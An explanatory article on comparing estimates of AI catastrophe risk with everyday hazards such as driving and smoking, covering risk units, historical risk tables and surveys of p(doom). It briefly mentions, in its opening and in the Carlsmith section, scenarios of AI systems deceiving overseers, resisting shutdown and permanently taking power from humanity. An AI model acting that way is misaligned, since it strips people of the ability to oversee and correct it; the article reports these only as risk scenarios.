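# Comparing AI catastrophe risk with everyday hazards such as driving and smoking

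## What a comparison between AI and everyday hazards claims

A risk comparison sets the size of one risk beside the size of another. Doctors, engineers and safety campaigners have used them for decades, mostly to help people grasp a probability that means little to them on its own. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), people now compare the chance of an AI catastrophe with the chance of dying in a car crash, on an aeroplane or from smoking. They mean different things by "catastrophe". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news report on a public argument that began in September 2026, covers both people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure and AI systems deceiving their overseers and resisting shutdown.

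Some people make these comparisons to raise concern. Axios, for example, says almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Others make them to lower concern, for instance by pointing out that cars kill people every day while an AI catastrophe is still conjecture. Both kinds of comparison depend on the same arithmetic, so readers can check them in the same way.

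### Size and acceptability

Suppose a landlord writes to his tenants that the old boiler in the basement gives each of them a 2-in-a-million chance of dying this year, while their drive to work gives them a 40-in-a-million chance. He therefore sees no reason to replace the boiler.

The letter claims that the boiler is 20 times less dangerous than the drive. This is a claim about size, and an engineer with good records could confirm or refute it. The letter also claims that the tenants should put up with the boiler. This is an acceptability claim, meaning a claim that people should accept or refuse a risk because they already accept or refuse another risk of similar size.

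The tenants can have a good case for a new boiler even if every figure in the landlord's letter is right. The drive gets them to work, whereas the old boiler gives them nothing that a new one would not. They also chose the drive, and they can slow down in the rain. Perhaps a cheap alarm would remove most of the boiler's danger, in which case its rank among other risks hardly matters. To get from the size of the risk to his conclusion, the landlord needs another premise, roughly that risks of the same size deserve the same treatment, and he has not argued for it. A tenant would be relying on the same premise if she replied that the boiler must go because it is as dangerous as the lift that inspectors closed last year.

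People sometimes go straight from comparing the size of two risks to saying which one deserves more worry. The National Safety Council, an American organisation that publishes accident statistics, did this in *Knowledge is power* (2015), a press release about its yearly table of risks. Its president, Deborah Hersman, said that "Americans worry about the wrong things", and gave as her example that car crashes kill 865 times as many people as commercial plane crashes. Whether people worry about the wrong things also depends on how much time they spend in cars and on what their worrying can achieve. Hersman may well have been right, since a driver can fasten a seat belt and a passenger can do very little about the aircraft, but that argument is separate from the ratio of deaths.

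Acceptability claims are sometimes reasonable, and they rely on a method engineers call "bootstrapping", which means comparing a proposed new risk with existing ones. *How to measure Risk?*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists it as one of three ways to set a limit on tolerable risk, alongside formal cost-benefit analysis and expert judgement. According to the slides, acceptable risk has no practical definition, and people's willingness to accept a risk depends on its benefits, whether they chose it, how familiar it is and how much control they have. Someone who bootstraps from driving to AI therefore has to show that the two risks are alike in these respects as well as in size.

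### The units

The claim about the relative size of the two risks has to be right before anyone can argue about acceptability, and it often fails because the two numbers are in different units.

The simplest unit is the **annual death risk**, the probability that a person dies of a given cause within one year. The estimate is the number of deaths in a year divided by the number of people at risk. Haugen and Rausand use old, rounded figures for American roads, dividing 50,000 deaths by 200 million people to get 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. Another of their slides puts the risk from cars at about 3 deaths per 1,000 people a year, twelve times as high. That is presumably a slip, because a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 600,000 road deaths a year in the same population. Multiplying a small probability by the population in this way is a quick check worth doing before comparing it with another.

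**Lifetime odds** give the probability that a person eventually dies of a given cause. The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* explains the method with accidental opioid overdoses, which killed 1 in 6,657 Americans in 2024. A person born that year had a life expectancy of 79.0 years, and 6,657 divided by 79 is 84, so the lifetime odds are 1 in 84. The calculation assumes the 2024 death rate will hold for about eight decades, and the Council calls the result an approximation. Both figures describe the same danger, but 1 in 84 looks far more alarming. Comparing one hazard's lifetime odds with another's annual risk therefore exaggerates the first hazard relative to the second by a factor of about 79.

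A **micromort** is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, credit the unit to Ronald Howard, who suggested it in the 1970s, and like it because it turns tiny fractions into whole numbers. A general anaesthetic carries a risk of death of about 1 in 100,000, or 10 micromorts, which on their figures equals the risk of riding 60 miles on a motorbike. They also calculate that accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes, which killed 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales in 2008, amount to roughly one micromort per person per day (18,000 ÷ (54 million × 365)). A figure in micromorts needs a stated exposure, such as per operation, per mile or per day. The American overdose figure above is 150 micromorts per year (1,000,000 ÷ 6,657), so comparing it with 10 micromorts per operation requires knowing how many operations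 a person has in a year.

Micromorts suit sudden deaths, but smoking kills slowly and mostly late in life. For such hazards, some analysts prefer **loss of life expectancy**, the average length of life that a hazard takes from the people exposed to it. The physicist Bernard Cohen popularised the measure, and Cohen and Lee (1979), *Catalog of risks*, applied it to a long list of dangers. In the basic calculation from Cohen (1985), *Risks in Our Society*, an average 40-year-old can expect another 34.8 years, so a 1% chance of immediate death reduces life expectancy by 0.01 × 34.8 = 0.348 years, or 127 days. This is an average over a hundred such people, of whom one loses all 34.8 years and the rest lose nothing. Unlike the units above, this measure gives more weight to a death at 20 than to a death at 80. A table in King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* puts the loss from cigarettes at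 2,250 days for men and the loss from motor accidents at 207, though its figures are old and serve only as illustration.

All of these units describe a single person. **Expected deaths** describe a group, and are calculated by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. If everyone runs the same risk, the sum is the number of people times the individual risk, according to NTNU's *Risk Metrics*. If a ferry carrying 300 people has a 1% chance of sinking this year and killing everyone aboard, the expected deaths are 0.01 × 300 = 3, the same as for a stretch of road where three people reliably die each year. Most people would feel that these situations are different. NTNU notes that a related measure, deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, also doesn't distinguish between people dying singly and many dying at once.

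The **hazard rate** is the rate at which an event occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. It matters for any danger that persists for years. If the rate is 1% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without the event is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%. The chance that it happens within the decade is therefore 9.6%, slightly less than the 10% given by adding the yearly risks. Over a century, the chance is 63%, while adding gives 100%. A constant rate fits Spiegelhalter and Pearson's comparison of each day's risk to a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets. A person whose number does not come up throws the ticket away and starts afresh the next day. In their version, smokers keep their old tickets, so their chance of "winning" rises with every year they smoke.

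### What p(doom) refers to

The AI risk figure in these comparisons is usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to a catastrophe. People often give it without defining the catastrophe or the period. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), calls the term actively harmful and lists some of its possible meanings. It can mean the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also be conditional on someone building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most mental work) or superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person). A conditional probability of 50% is compatible with a very low overall risk if the speaker doubts that anyone will build such a system.

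Axios reports side by side two estimates of AI risk that differ widely in meaning. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger specified an event and a period, so a reader could convert his figure into yearly deaths. Amodei's words, as quoted, include neither, so his figure can't be converted this way, and the higher percentage doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger.

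The most important ambiguity in comparing AI risk with driving or smoking is whether the risk is of extinction or of existential catastrophe. Extinction is the death of all humans. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, quoted in a reader's comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction and also a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects that people may live through, for example if AI systems hold all power permanently. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the word "existential" suggests a threat to existence and so hides the outcomes that people survive.

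Road statistics count the dead. If someone gives existential catastrophe a probability of 10% and thinks that humanity survives in half of those futures, then their probability of extinction is 5%, and anyone who enters the full 10% as the chance that everybody dies has doubled it. (The other half could still include a great many deaths. They would need an estimate of their own.)

### Counted risks and judged risks

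These comparisons usually use driving and smoking because both hazards are common, nearly everyone has been in a car and known a smoker, and officials count the deaths. Using 2021 data, the National Safety Council put an American's lifetime odds of dying in a motor-vehicle crash at 1 in 93, between suicide (1 in 91) and falls (1 in 98). It gave no odds for aeroplane passengers because it leaves out any cause with fewer than 20 deaths that year, to avoid odds that would be unstable from one year to the next.

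By that rule, an AI catastrophe could not appear in the table, because none has ever happened and there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Haugen and Rausand distinguish two kinds of numbers in industrial safety. The first is estimated from experience and describes what has happened at a plant. The second comes from models and whatever data exist, and expresses "our knowledge and belief" about what a future activity will do. Every p(doom) is a number of this second kind, while the road toll is of the first.

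Spiegelhalter and Pearson favour the view that all probabilities, including the risk of a motorbike ride, are judgements based on the available information. On that view, a road-death rate and a probability of AI extinction are both judgements, but they have different support. The road-death rate is based on many thousands of deaths, and next year's figures can be used to correct it if it is off. Estimates of AI extinction risk rely on arguments about systems that mostly do not exist yet, and reasonable people who have read the same arguments reach very different probabilities.

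Cohen met the same difficulty with nuclear power. In *Reactor Accident Risks in Perspective* he argued that very large reactor accidents are hypothetical and that people should compare them with hypothetical accidents from other energy sources. Taken strictly, this advice would rule out comparing AI with driving. But Cohen himself preferred to convert all risks into loss of life expectancy, and he put the loss from American reactor accidents at 0.01 days, or about 15 minutes. Using a common measure seems more sensible here, since a government or a person with limited money and attention has to rank counted and uncounted dangers together somehow, though readers then need to know which of the two numbers is a count.

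### The steps of a comparison

A sound comparison has five steps. They are best taken in order, because a writer who chooses the unit before defining the event and the period can end up with a precise figure that doesn't measure any clearly defined risk.

1. **Choose the everyday hazard.** Find its death rate, and state whose rate it is: all residents of a country, all drivers, or people who smoke a pack a day. An average over a whole population is not the risk of any particular member of it.
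2. **Choose the AI estimate.** Record who made it, which event it refers to, over what period, and on what conditions.
3. **Convert both into the same unit.** Write down each assumption that the conversion needs, such as a constant hazard rate or the share of humanity that dies.
4. **Check what the unit leaves out.** Two hazards with equal expected deaths may still differ in who chose them, who benefits, and whether anyone remains afterwards to recover.
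5. **Present the result.** Give the unit, the period and the origin of each number, and keep the claim about size apart from any acceptability claim, so that a reader can agree with the arithmetic and still reject the verdict.

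## Choosing an everyday hazard and finding its death rate

Scientists have compiled lists of everyday risks since the 1960s, so there are many figures for driving and smoking to compare with an AI estimate, but the figures disagree. In one list, smoking cigarettes shortens a woman's life by 800 days, but a later list by the same physicist puts the loss at 3.9 years. Some of these differences are corrections. Others arise because the compilers measured different things, and people who copy a table often leave out the notes that would explain this.

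### Where the lists came from

The early lists mostly grew out of arguments about radiation. F. D. Sowby's *Radiation and Other Risks* appeared in 1965 in *Health Physics*, a journal of radiation safety. In November 1978 Victor Rothschild, a British biologist who had run the government's policy think tank, presented the idea on television in the BBC's Richard Dimbleby Lecture. He advised people to look at the risks they ignore before they panic about the ones they fear. The BBC published a revised text as *Risk* (1978), and the *Wall Street Journal* reprinted the address the following May. *Nature* attacked the lecture in an editorial headed "Rothschild's numerate arrogance".

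Two longer lists followed in 1979. In *Analyzing the daily risks of life*, the physicist Richard Wilson (1979) listed activities that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of death, including smoking 1.4 cigarettes, travelling 300 miles by car, spending three hours in a coal mine and eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter (because of a mould toxin that can cause liver cancer). The other list, Cohen and Lee's catalogue, covered coffee, marital status and army service in Vietnam as well as diseases and accidents. It also compared radiation from the nuclear industry with the risks of competing activities.

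Analysts and officials increasingly recommended such comparisons in response to rising public fear of hazardous technologies, according to a later review, *Risk comparisons and risk communication*.

Cohen used his catalogue to defend nuclear power. In *Radiation Pollution and Cancer* (1982), he calculated that if the United States got all its electricity from nuclear plants, the danger to an average American would equal that of smoking one cigarette every ten years. That figure used accident estimates from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. With estimates from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of nuclear power, it rose to one cigarette every ten weeks.

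The two organisations disagreed about how often meltdowns would happen and how many people each would kill. The NRC expected one meltdown in every 20,000 years of plant operation, with 400 deaths on average, which gives 400 ÷ 20,000 = 0.02 deaths per plant per year. The UCS expected one in every 2,000 years, with 5,000 deaths, which gives about 2.5. Cohen's argument held even with the higher figure, since he estimated that air pollution from an equivalent coal plant caused 20 deaths a year. But the comparison with cigarettes changed by a factor of about 50 depending on whose model he used.

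US Nuclear Energy's *Energy related disasters and loss of life expectancy* reprints a passage from Cohen's 1990 book in which he complained that reporters treated these comparisons as his opinion. He said they were straightforward mathematics and had made him a nuclear advocate, not the other way round. The mathematics is straightforward, but the accident estimates were judgements, and his conclusion that nuclear power is "acceptably safe" is a claim about how much risk is acceptable.

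He updated the catalogue in 1991 and summarised it in *How To Rank Risks* (2002), an article for the American Council on Science and Health. The article ends with the claim that the perceived risk of nuclear power is a thousand times the actual risk.

Readers have reason to check the figures for driving and smoking, though none of this makes them wrong. The best list of checks comes from a 1988 manual on risk communication published by the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), an American trade body. CMA's *Appendix B Tables List* reprints many of the well-known tables and warns that most tables of this kind exist to make a particular point. It advises readers to find the original source of any statistic. Under nearly every table, it also warns that using the data for comparisons "can damage your credibility".

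### How a death rate becomes days of life

A single 1% chance of death at age 40 reduces life expectancy by 127 days, according to the calculation described earlier. The loss from driving is harder to calculate because driving carries a small risk every year. Cohen explains that the losses have to be added up over a lifetime, and he and Lee used a computer to do this.

The calculation goes age by age. For each age *a*, take the chance *S(a)* that a person lives that long, the chance *h(a)* that the hazard kills them during that year, and the number of years *e(a)* they would otherwise have had left. Multiply the three, then add the products for all ages:

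loss of life expectancy ≈ Σ *S(a)* × *h(a)* × *e(a)*

A hand calculation roughly reproduces Cohen and Lee's figure of 207 days. One of CMA's tables, using data from about the same period as the catalogue, gives 210 motor-vehicle deaths per million Americans a year. If this rate holds throughout a 74-year life, about the American average then, and each victim loses half of that, or 37 years, the average loss is 74 × 0.00021 × 37 = 0.575 years, or 210 days. The close match is partly luck, since young adults die on the roads more often than other people and lose more than 37 years each, but it confirms that 207 days is an average over the whole population.

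Measuring the risk of smoking takes an extra step because a death certificate may record lung cancer or a heart attack, which also kill people who never smoked. An analyst therefore compares the death rates of smokers and non-smokers at each age, works out how long each group lives on average, and takes the difference.

The table below gives some of the 1979 results as CMA reprints them. CMA left out marital status, so the two rows on it come from *General Employee Radiological Training*, a US Department of Energy (DOE) course with a very similar list.

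| Hazard | Average loss (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Being an unmarried man | 3,500 | DOE |
| Smoking cigarettes (men) | 2,250 | CMA |
| Being an unmarried woman | 1,600 | DOE |
| Being 30% overweight | 1,300 | CMA |
| Being 20% overweight | 900 | CMA |
| Smoking cigarettes (women) | 800 | CMA |
| Motor-vehicle accidents | 207 | CMA |
| All catastrophes combined | 3.5 | CMA |
| Reactor accidents, if all US power were nuclear (UCS) | 2 | CMA |
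| Reactor accidents, if all US power were nuclear (NRC) | 0.02 | CMA |

These estimates have changed from one publication to the next. The loss for women who smoke rose from 800 days to 3.9 years (about 1,420 days) in Cohen's 1991 update, while the loss for men rose only from 2,250 days to 6.6 years (about 2,410). The figure for coffee rose from 6 days in 1979 to 26 days in the 1990 book, where the entry is for two cups a day. The loss from the average American's alcohol use is 130 days in CMA, 230 in the 1990 book and 365 in DOE. A writer who quotes one of these figures should at least give its year.

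The losses listed for catastrophes matter most for a comparison with AI, and they are tiny. In the 1990 book, hurricanes and tornadoes, airline crashes, and dam failures each shorten the average American's life by one day. Compilers have to make separate estimates for catastrophes that have never happened, as Cohen did for reactors. His 1991 summary mentions an asteroid impact that could wipe out nearly everyone, which he expected once in a million years, but gives no loss in days for it. By the rough method above, the loss for an American with today's life expectancy of 79 is 79 × 0.000001 × 39.5 years, or a little over one day, which is about the same as the loss from hurricanes and tornadoes.

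### Causes and correlations

The table ranks being an unmarried man well above smoking. The 3,500 days, or nearly ten years, is the gap in life expectancy between married and unmarried men, and marriage itself may cause only some of it. Men who are ill, poor or drinking heavily are less likely to marry and more likely to die early, so married men would live longer even if marriage had no effect. Marriage may also help directly, since a wife may notice a symptom that her husband ignores.

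In his 1991 summary, as ACSH reports it, Cohen is careful to write that poor social connections "correlate" with a loss of nine years, and he gives being single, at five years, as one example. A few paragraphs later he is less careful, and states that a 1% increase in unemployment "results in" 37,000 deaths a year. The DOE course doesn't distinguish correlation from causation at all. Under the heading "Health Risk", it lists unmarried men at the top and a yearly radiation dose near the bottom, at 10 days. An employee who reads the list would naturally conclude that staying single is 350 times as dangerous as the radiation.

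In his 1982 paper, Cohen pointed out that Colorado, Wyoming and New Mexico have high natural radiation, yet the cancer death rate among white men there is about a fifth below the national average. He accepted that this does not show that radiation is harmless, because people in those states differ from other Americans in many other ways.

The 1,100 days for coal mining in the 1979 list include the effects of accidents and lung disease, both of which mining causes, but CMA notes that they may also reflect miners' smoking, diet and access to doctors. By Cohen's 1991 figures, fatal accidents take only 167 days off miners' life expectancy, so most of the 1,100 must come from disease or from something else about miners' lives. Being overweight presents a similar problem. Cohen associates being 20% overweight with 130% more deaths from diabetes but only 10% more from cancer, and other habits could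 account for some of either increase.

Driving and smoking are better choices for a comparison. A crash plainly causes a crash death. The figure for smoking, like the figure for marriage, starts as a difference between groups, but decades of other research show that tobacco smoke causes the diseases involved.

### Micromorts and microlives

Ronald Howard, who proposed the micromort, helped found decision analysis, the study of how to make choices under uncertainty. The micromort suits decisions about a single event, such as a parachute jump, that either kills the person or leaves their prospects unchanged.

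Almost nobody dies of one cigarette, and the harm it does depends on the thousands smoked before and after it. Spiegelhalter therefore proposed a companion unit, the microlife, which is half an hour of life expectancy. It is called that because a young adult with 57 years left has about a million half-hours to live (57 × 365 × 48 = 998,640).

In a chart that Jen Christiansen drew from Spiegelhalter's data, smoking six cigarettes corresponds to a loss of three microlives, or 15 minutes of life per cigarette. At that rate, a pack-a-day smoker loses five hours of life for every day of smoking 20 cigarettes. The 15-minute figure is the total loss from a lifetime of smoking divided by the number of cigarettes smoked. The data are averages for men over 35 with lifelong habits, and the chart includes a warning that no loss can be attributed to a single cigarette.

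The damage can also be expressed as extra years of age. *How old are you, really?*, a paper on explaining long-term risks to the public, starts from the fact that an adult's yearly risk of death grows by roughly 10% with each year of age. If a habit multiplies that risk by *r*, the person has the risk of someone about 10 × ln(*r*) years older. Smoking 20 cigarettes a day multiplies the risk by 2.20, and 10 × ln(2.20) is 7.9, so a 40-year-old who smokes that much has roughly the yearly risk of death of a 48-year-old non-smoker.

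An article in the online magazine Plus describes a simple way to express the risks of crashes and cigarettes in the same unit, which is to divide a lifetime risk by the roughly 30,000 days in a lifetime. A 25% lifetime risk of death from smoking becomes about 8 micromorts a day. This method ignores the delay between smoking and death, and according to the article, none of the available methods is entirely satisfactory.

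Loss of life expectancy accounts for the delay better. One micromort reduces a 40-year-old's life expectancy by about 18 minutes, based on Cohen's figure of 34.8 remaining years. This is slightly more than the loss from one cigarette, based on Spiegelhalter's data.

### Current figures for roads and tobacco

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) keeps the official count of road deaths in the United States. Potter (2026) reports its latest figures in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. NHTSA counted 39,254 deaths in 2024, the most recent year with full data, and estimates 16,750 for the first half of 2026, down 2.5% from the same months of 2025. In a population of about 340 million, the 2024 total comes to 115 micromorts per person per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700. This is about half the rate behind Cohen and Lee's figure of 207 days. At this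 lower rate, the rough method above gives a loss of about 130 days.

The National Safety Council's estimates are higher. For the same half-year it has 18,460 deaths, 10% more than NHTSA, according to Land Line's trucking-news report *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026). The Council includes crashes off public roads, such as in driveways and car parks, and deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. Either figure will do for a comparison with AI, where the estimates differ by far more than 10%, but a writer shouldn't switch sources from one year to the next.

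The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 1.19 million road deaths worldwide for 2021, or about 150 micromorts per person. It estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including deaths from secondhand smoke. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has long estimated that smoking kills more than 480,000 people a year in the United States.

The tobacco totals are estimates of how many people would not have died if nobody smoked. To estimate the deaths caused by smoking, Mattson, Pollack and Cullen (1987), in *What are the odds that smoking will kill you?*, took smokers' death rate from each disease and subtracted the rate that other causes would have produced anyway. Their only data broken down by amount smoked came from studies in the late 1950s, so they scaled those data to 1982 death rates. They concluded that up to a third of heavy smokers aged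 35 would die before 85 of a disease caused by smoking.

Death totals like these can change a lot as methods and data improve. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a lesson from the US government's nuclear-waste programme, uses a 1970s estimate of 150,000 American smoking deaths a year, less than a third of CDC's figure. In the research behind the lesson, members of the League of Women Voters put the number at only 6,900 and students at 2,400.

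Estimates of the life lost per cigarette vary too. A statistics page from Seattle Central, a college, cites an estimate of 5 minutes by Wilson and a colleague. *A Fistful of Risks*, in the magazine *Discover*, gives 12 minutes but adds that it would be silly to take such figures literally. In 2024 Sarah Jackson and colleagues at University College London estimated about 20 minutes for British smokers, 17 for men and 22 for women. The estimates differ because smokers lose different amounts of life in each dataset and analysts assume different numbers of cigarettes smoked. Cohen's figure of 6.6 years lost, spread over a pack a day for 50 years, gives 9 to 10 minutes per cigarette.

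### How the choice of figure changes the ranking

Smoking is more dangerous than driving on most measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, as the table below shows for the United States. The driving figures are all based on 2024 road deaths, including pedestrians and cyclists. The smoking figures are the CDC's total, Wilson's one micromort per 1.4 cigarettes, Seattle Central's 25% lifetime risk for a pack a day, and Cohen's 1991 figure for men's loss of life expectancy.

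| Measure | Driving | Smoking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year, whole country | 39,254 | 480,000 | 12 |
| Life expectancy lost per person exposed | 130 days | 2,410 days | 18 |
| Lifetime risk per person exposed | 1 in 110 | 1 in 4 | 27 |
| Risk per day per person exposed | 0.32 micromorts | 14 micromorts | 45 |

The ratio is lowest for national deaths because nearly every American travels by road and only a minority smoke. Counting only smokers raises it. As CMA observes, every risk looks worse when the analyst counts only the most exposed people, and many tables mix the two kinds of entry without saying so. The daily figure exaggerates smoking relative to the lifetime one, since people smoke for perhaps 50 years but use the roads all their lives. Years of life bring the ratio down again, partly because smokers tend to die later than crash victims. (The figures also come from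 different decades, so the ratios are only approximate.)

For some people, driving is the greater risk in the short term. Discover puts the risk that someone aged 14 to 25 dies in a car accident at 1 in 3,500, which, given its size, must be a yearly figure. A 20-year-old who has just started smoking is far more likely to die in a car this year than from a disease caused by smoking. If she keeps smoking, cigarettes are a much greater danger than driving over her lifetime. Someone could therefore make her smoking look harmless by quoting only the one-year comparison, even if every number were accurate.

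The risk of driving also depends on the unit of exposure. NHTSA's rate for 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so one micromort corresponds to about 91 miles, and Wilson's 300-mile trip would carry 3.3 micromorts instead of one. His estimate of the risk looks too low even for the 1970s. At one micromort per 300 miles, the 210 micromorts a year in CMA's table would mean that the average American, children included, travelled 63,000 miles a year by car. His cigarette entry agrees better with the table. A pack a day for 50 years is 365,000 cigarettes, which at 1.4 cigarettes per micromort gives a 26% chance of death, very close to the table's 25%.

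The risk sounds even lower for a single car trip, which *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, an article from the 1980s, says has about a 1 in 4 million chance of killing you. In the article, the psychologist Paul Slovic points out that people make about 50,000 trips in a lifetime. He hoped that thinking about all of them would persuade more drivers to wear seat belts. The article says that about 1 in 140 people die in a car accident, but 50,000 trips at 1 in 4 million each give a risk of about 1 in 80, so at least one of its figures is wrong.

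All of these figures are averages, and few drivers face the average risk. In the first half of 2026, Illinois had 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.02 nationally, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). Men are 2.3 times as likely as women to die in a crash, according to Discover. About 30% of the road deaths in 2024 involved a driver over the alcohol limit. According to CMA, speeding home from a party just before dawn is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket. The national rate is therefore too high for a sober, careful driver, though her risk isn't zero, since other people's drunk driving can kill her too.

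The best everyday figure to compare with AI extinction risk is usually the yearly risk averaged over everyone, which is about 115 micromorts for American roads. Extinction would kill people whether or not they used AI, so the AI risk has no equivalent of a rate per mile or per cigarette. The smoker's 1 in 4 is still a fair comparison when the question is how large a risk some people take with their own lives, as long as the AI figure also covers a lifetime.

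## Choosing an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0% to 100%, so a writer can always find one that makes AI look safer or more dangerous than driving. Much of the spread arises because people are answering different questions, though they also disagree about AI. Before using an estimate, it helps to find out which event it refers to, by when and on what conditions, who gave it, and how they arrived at it.

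### The event, the period and the conditions

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe can depend more on which event is chosen than on which expert is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests). The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, also by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. None of these figures is a probability of extinction.

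Journalists sometimes overlook differences in how estimates define catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, an Indian news report, says Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the chance of AI killing all humans at 10%. It then presents a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts as less alarming. In the experts' study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses by 2030, so it need not kill anyone. The experts also put the chance above 10% for each of 18 separate risks, so NDTV's single figure of 10% understates their concern.

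The period is just as easy to get wrong. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate as "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", which means by about September 2036. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", although the article itself has the right period. Spreading the same 10% over the roughly four years left in this decade, instead of ten, more than doubles the yearly risk.

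Some estimates are conditional. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Calculating an overall risk also requires the probability of that condition and the risk if it isn't met. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and that either would reduce the risk to 10%, their overall estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

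Other forecasters may assume a condition without stating it. A reader's comment on an article by Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, suggests that some optimistic forecasts already assume governments will restrict AI. A low forecast that assumes restrictions is no argument against them, just as the current number of road deaths, with speed limits in place, is no argument against speed limits.

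### Who gives the estimates, and how

Many of the best-known figures are personal judgements. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger gave his own estimate and not a company forecast. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hinton telling the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

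In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe into six steps, from the technology becoming feasible to humanity permanently losing power, and estimated how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the six probabilities gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Because he gave a figure for each step, a reader who thinks one step is twice as likely can double the total. A weakness of the method is that slightly overcautious estimates compound, since six steps at 80% each multiply to only 26%.

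In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams, and then revised them. In the results, published in 2023, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

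AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The group carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results of that round.

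| Source | Event | By when | Condition | Who and how | Figure | Is the event death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | None | Published AI researchers, questionnaire | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Partly |
| AI Impacts' 2024 survey, via Portfolio | Same | No date | None | Same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Partly |
| 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | Superforecasters and AI experts, after debate | Medians 0.38% and 3% | Yes |
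| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress | Experts, questionnaire | Medians 2% (slow) and 10% (rapid) | Yes, but not extinction |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | None | One philosopher, six steps multiplied | 5%, later over 10% | Not necessarily |
| Hubinger, via Nolan | All humans die | About 2036 | None stated | Personal judgement | Over 10% | Yes |
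| Hinton, via Axios | Extinction | No date | None stated | Personal judgement | 10–20% | Yes |
| Amodei, via Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | None stated | Personal judgement | 25% | Not stated |

### What a survey figure depends on

The AI Impacts figures are the most widely quoted, often as probabilities of extinction, but the question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts acknowledges in the *FAQ* on its methods that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low. The 10% median therefore can't be compared with a road-death rate as if it were the chance that everyone dies.

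Wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the question. One asks about any catastrophe from AI, another adds "within the next 100 years", and the third asks only about catastrophes that happen because humans cannot control AI. In the 2022 round, according to Nolan, the median was 5% for AI in general and 10% for loss of control. The second figure should not be higher than the first, since every catastrophe from loss of control is also a catastrophe from AI. No respondent gave both answers, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely.

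The researchers' forecasts of AI progress are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 round, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098.

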